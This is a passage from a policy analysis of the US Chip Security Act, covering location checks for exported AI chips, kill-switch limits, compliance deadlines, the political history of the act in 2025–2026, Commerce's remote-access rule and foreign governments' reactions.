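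The clause prevents anyone from claiming that Congress ordered Commerce to require off-switches, but it doesn't ban Commerce from requiring them. This matters most for the stronger mechanisms that the Act would let Commerce demand later. A lawyer for Nvidia would argue that Congress plainly meant to keep off-switches out of the whole scheme. A lawyer for Commerce could reply that the clause doesn't apply to these mechanisms because the Act permits Commerce to require them but doesn't direct it to. Commerce might also try to use its other export-control powers, which the amendment leaves intact.

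Nvidia's side would have the better argument about what Congress intended, because the June amendment dropped two study requirements from the original bill. One was for a study of ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips, which critics of the Senate bill saw as a step towards remote disabling. The other was for a study of workload verification. But Commerce could still study any other method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which could include disabling smuggled chips.

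A foreign buyer who wanted firm protection would need the law to state what the Secretary may not require, and Congress could still repeal that limit later.

Another clause rules out directing Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical hardware changes. A mandate with this limit would suit ping-based checks but would not bring about designs such as FlexHEG, which need new parts.

### The latest date for each duty

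The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, they would fall as follows.

| Step | Latest date, June 2026 amendment | Latest date, May 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 | No such step |
| Commerce proposes rules | 27 September 2027 | No such step |
| Commerce requires a mechanism for exported chips | 31 December 2027 | 29 June 2027 |
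| Commerce requires reports of diversion or failed checks | 31 December 2027, but optional | 29 June 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2027 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2030, but optional | 31 December 2029, if it finds any appropriate |

The amendment calls for three more annual studies after the first, with the last due at the end of 2031. If the two-year limit restarts with each study, Commerce could still be adding mechanisms at the end of 2033. These are the latest dates allowed, and Rehman wants the public to press Commerce to move faster. Commerce could also miss them, since the amendment includes no penalty for doing so.

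The requirement reads most naturally as applying to shipments and transfers made after it takes effect, so moving the first deadline from 180 days to a year would leave more chips outside it. An H100 already installed in Malaysia, for example, would not be covered until its owner sold or moved it. If computing capacity abroad grew 2.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for Nvidia's chips as a whole, the uncovered stock would grow by about another 50% during the extra 185 days.

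The waiver could delay the requirement further. To use it, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that its existing export powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. These conditions are demanding, and Commerce would have to support its findings with detailed figures. But Commerce would also judge those findings itself, and Huawei's growing output might eventually help Commerce make the case.

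### Why the 2025 attempt failed

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it because few members want to vote against the military budget. In 2025 Huizenga filed the Chip Security Act as an amendment to that year's bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the amendment did not become law.

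A different measure, the GAIN AI Act, came closer to becoming law. It would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for Nvidia's advanced AI chips. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and that negotiators removed it from the final package. This happened late in the year, when House and Senate leaders were merging two versions of a very long bill. At that stage, a company needs to persuade only a few people to drop a provision. Weeks later, the administration approved H200 sales to China.

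In 2026 the Chip Security Act had much more support before the final negotiations began. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March to advance it, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By September Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to put Cotton's version into a large amendment to the defence bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). That month the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, led a letter urging congressional leaders to leave it out.

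In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after acknowledging a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. US officials reportedly suspected the former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records on 19 November showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

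Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, argues that this also gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms while they still could. The motive is plausible, but the article cites no Republican who admits to it.

The events at Nvidia can't have influenced the committee vote or Wicker's decision, since both came earlier. They probably mattered in the final negotiations, where the company had won in 2025, because its position had become politically risky to defend.

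### Where the bill stood on 3 December 2026

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act and two related measures to the defense bill. Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, that the House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that the three bills had changed very little. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the chip bills.

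Leaders had not yet released the final text, but Eastland's sources expected it within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the package and the president would have to sign it. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Act's chances looked good. Earlier the same day, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. Scott's approval probably justifies a higher figure. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the package because he wants the military spending.

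Eastland describes the agreed measure as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on chips sent abroad, so inspections or stock counts may well still qualify. It is less certain whether exporters must notify BIS. Roll Call described Cotton's version in September as requiring exporters to report diversion and tampering, while Huizenga's June amendment made reporting optional. After "minimal changes", reporting could be either mandatory or optional, depending on which version the negotiators started from.

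Of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the Match Act would restrict sales of equipment for making them. If Overwatch passes, Chinese companies will have fewer legal ways to get Blackwell chips and more reason to smuggle them, which would make a working location check more valuable.

### The rule on remote access

The Chip Security Act wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting GPUs in Malaysia. Commerce addressed this separately in its interim rule on remote access, issued on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. Eastland reports that Commerce acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

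Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule covers some new shipments and some chips already in place. An exporter needs a licence for certain shipments to a foreign data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre operator may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has.

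The second part gives Commerce some authority over how an owner uses an H100 that left the US years ago, without relying on any mechanism in the chip. Neither a ping nor a workload report shows who is renting a GPU, so Commerce would have to learn about a breach from the operator's records, an informant or the customer. Even the operator might not know if a Chinese company had rented the GPUs through a subsidiary that hid its ownership. Enforcing the rule therefore takes different evidence from enforcing the Chip Security Act, and a data centre could comply with one while breaking the other.

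Commerce can withdraw the rule because it issued the rule itself. Congress is considering firmer authority. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require a licence for remote access itself when it finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Overwatch Act also contains provisions on remote access by Chinese AI companies.

### Governments on the receiving end

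China has objected to the legislation in general terms. Roll Call quotes a Chinese government statement from earlier in 2026 that these and similar measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order" and disrupt chip supply chains. The statement doesn't mention backdoors, and neither did Beijing's statements in November.

The Act could revive that complaint. The June amendment covers any advanced data-centre chip exported to a foreign country, including chips that Commerce has licensed for China. If H200 sales resumed, Nvidia might have to ship the chip to Chinese companies under an American law that requires tracking. Beijing could refuse to allow those sales, and it would have much better evidence for its complaint than it had with the H20.

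The Dutch government has objected to the Match Act on behalf of ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. In January 2025 two European commissioners criticised American limits on AI-chip exports to some EU countries. Neither objection was to a location check. The commissioners wanted more American chips, and a government that wants the same might accept tracking if it brought faster approvals.

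Some host governments have tightened their own controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over false statements about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In May, the White House announced that the United Arab Emirates had agreed to strengthen its protections against diversion. In July, Malaysia began requiring a permit for exports of American AI chips. These steps show that the three governments were willing to act against smuggling under their own laws, but not that any of them would accept a US law requiring machines on their territory to report to an American company.

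The June amendment would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries whose privacy or data laws restrict what companies can send abroad, and to allow some flexibility. A host government could use such a law to block pings, and Commerce could respond by accepting audits. If the host also kept inspectors out, Commerce could refuse further exports. The host would therefore have considerable influence over the kind of mechanism used, but could avoid having one only by going without the chips.

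Commerce's unequal treatment of companies could cause more friction than the checks themselves. An American cloud company could qualify by certifying its own stock, but a Malaysian company could do so only if Commerce judged it reliable. Two data centres on the same industrial estate could then face different rules because of where their owners were based, and the local owner would probably complain to its government.

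### Foster's licence to run

Unlike any of these measures, Foster's plan for 2027 would make it possible to stop a chip from running, because advanced processors would have to verify an operating licence first. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would not block the plan, since it limits only how that Act may be interpreted and does not bind a later Congress.

Foster's party will have majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But a president friendly to Nvidia could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Foster would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The unanimous committee vote for location checks suggests that many Republicans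 are willing to regulate Nvidia, but the version they backed came from a bill whose sponsors had spent a year assuring companies that it required no kill switch.

The Chip Security Act gives a rough idea of how long it takes to make a mechanism compulsory. If the president signs it at the end of December 2026 and Commerce uses the whole year allowed, the first requirement will take effect about 31 months after the bill was introduced. Nobody has yet demonstrated the licensing mechanism on an Nvidia GPU. If a bill requiring it were introduced in January 2027 and moved at the same pace as the Chip Security Act, it would take effect in the second half of 2029.

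Foster would also have to decide who signs the licences, on what grounds they may refuse, and who hears appeals, because the licensing papers left these questions open. The Chip Security Act is a poor model because it gives almost every decision to Commerce and exempts those decisions from ordinary judicial review. That may be tolerable when the worst likely result of a mistake is an unwanted inspection, but it would be much harder to defend if a mistake could switch off a hospital's GPUs.
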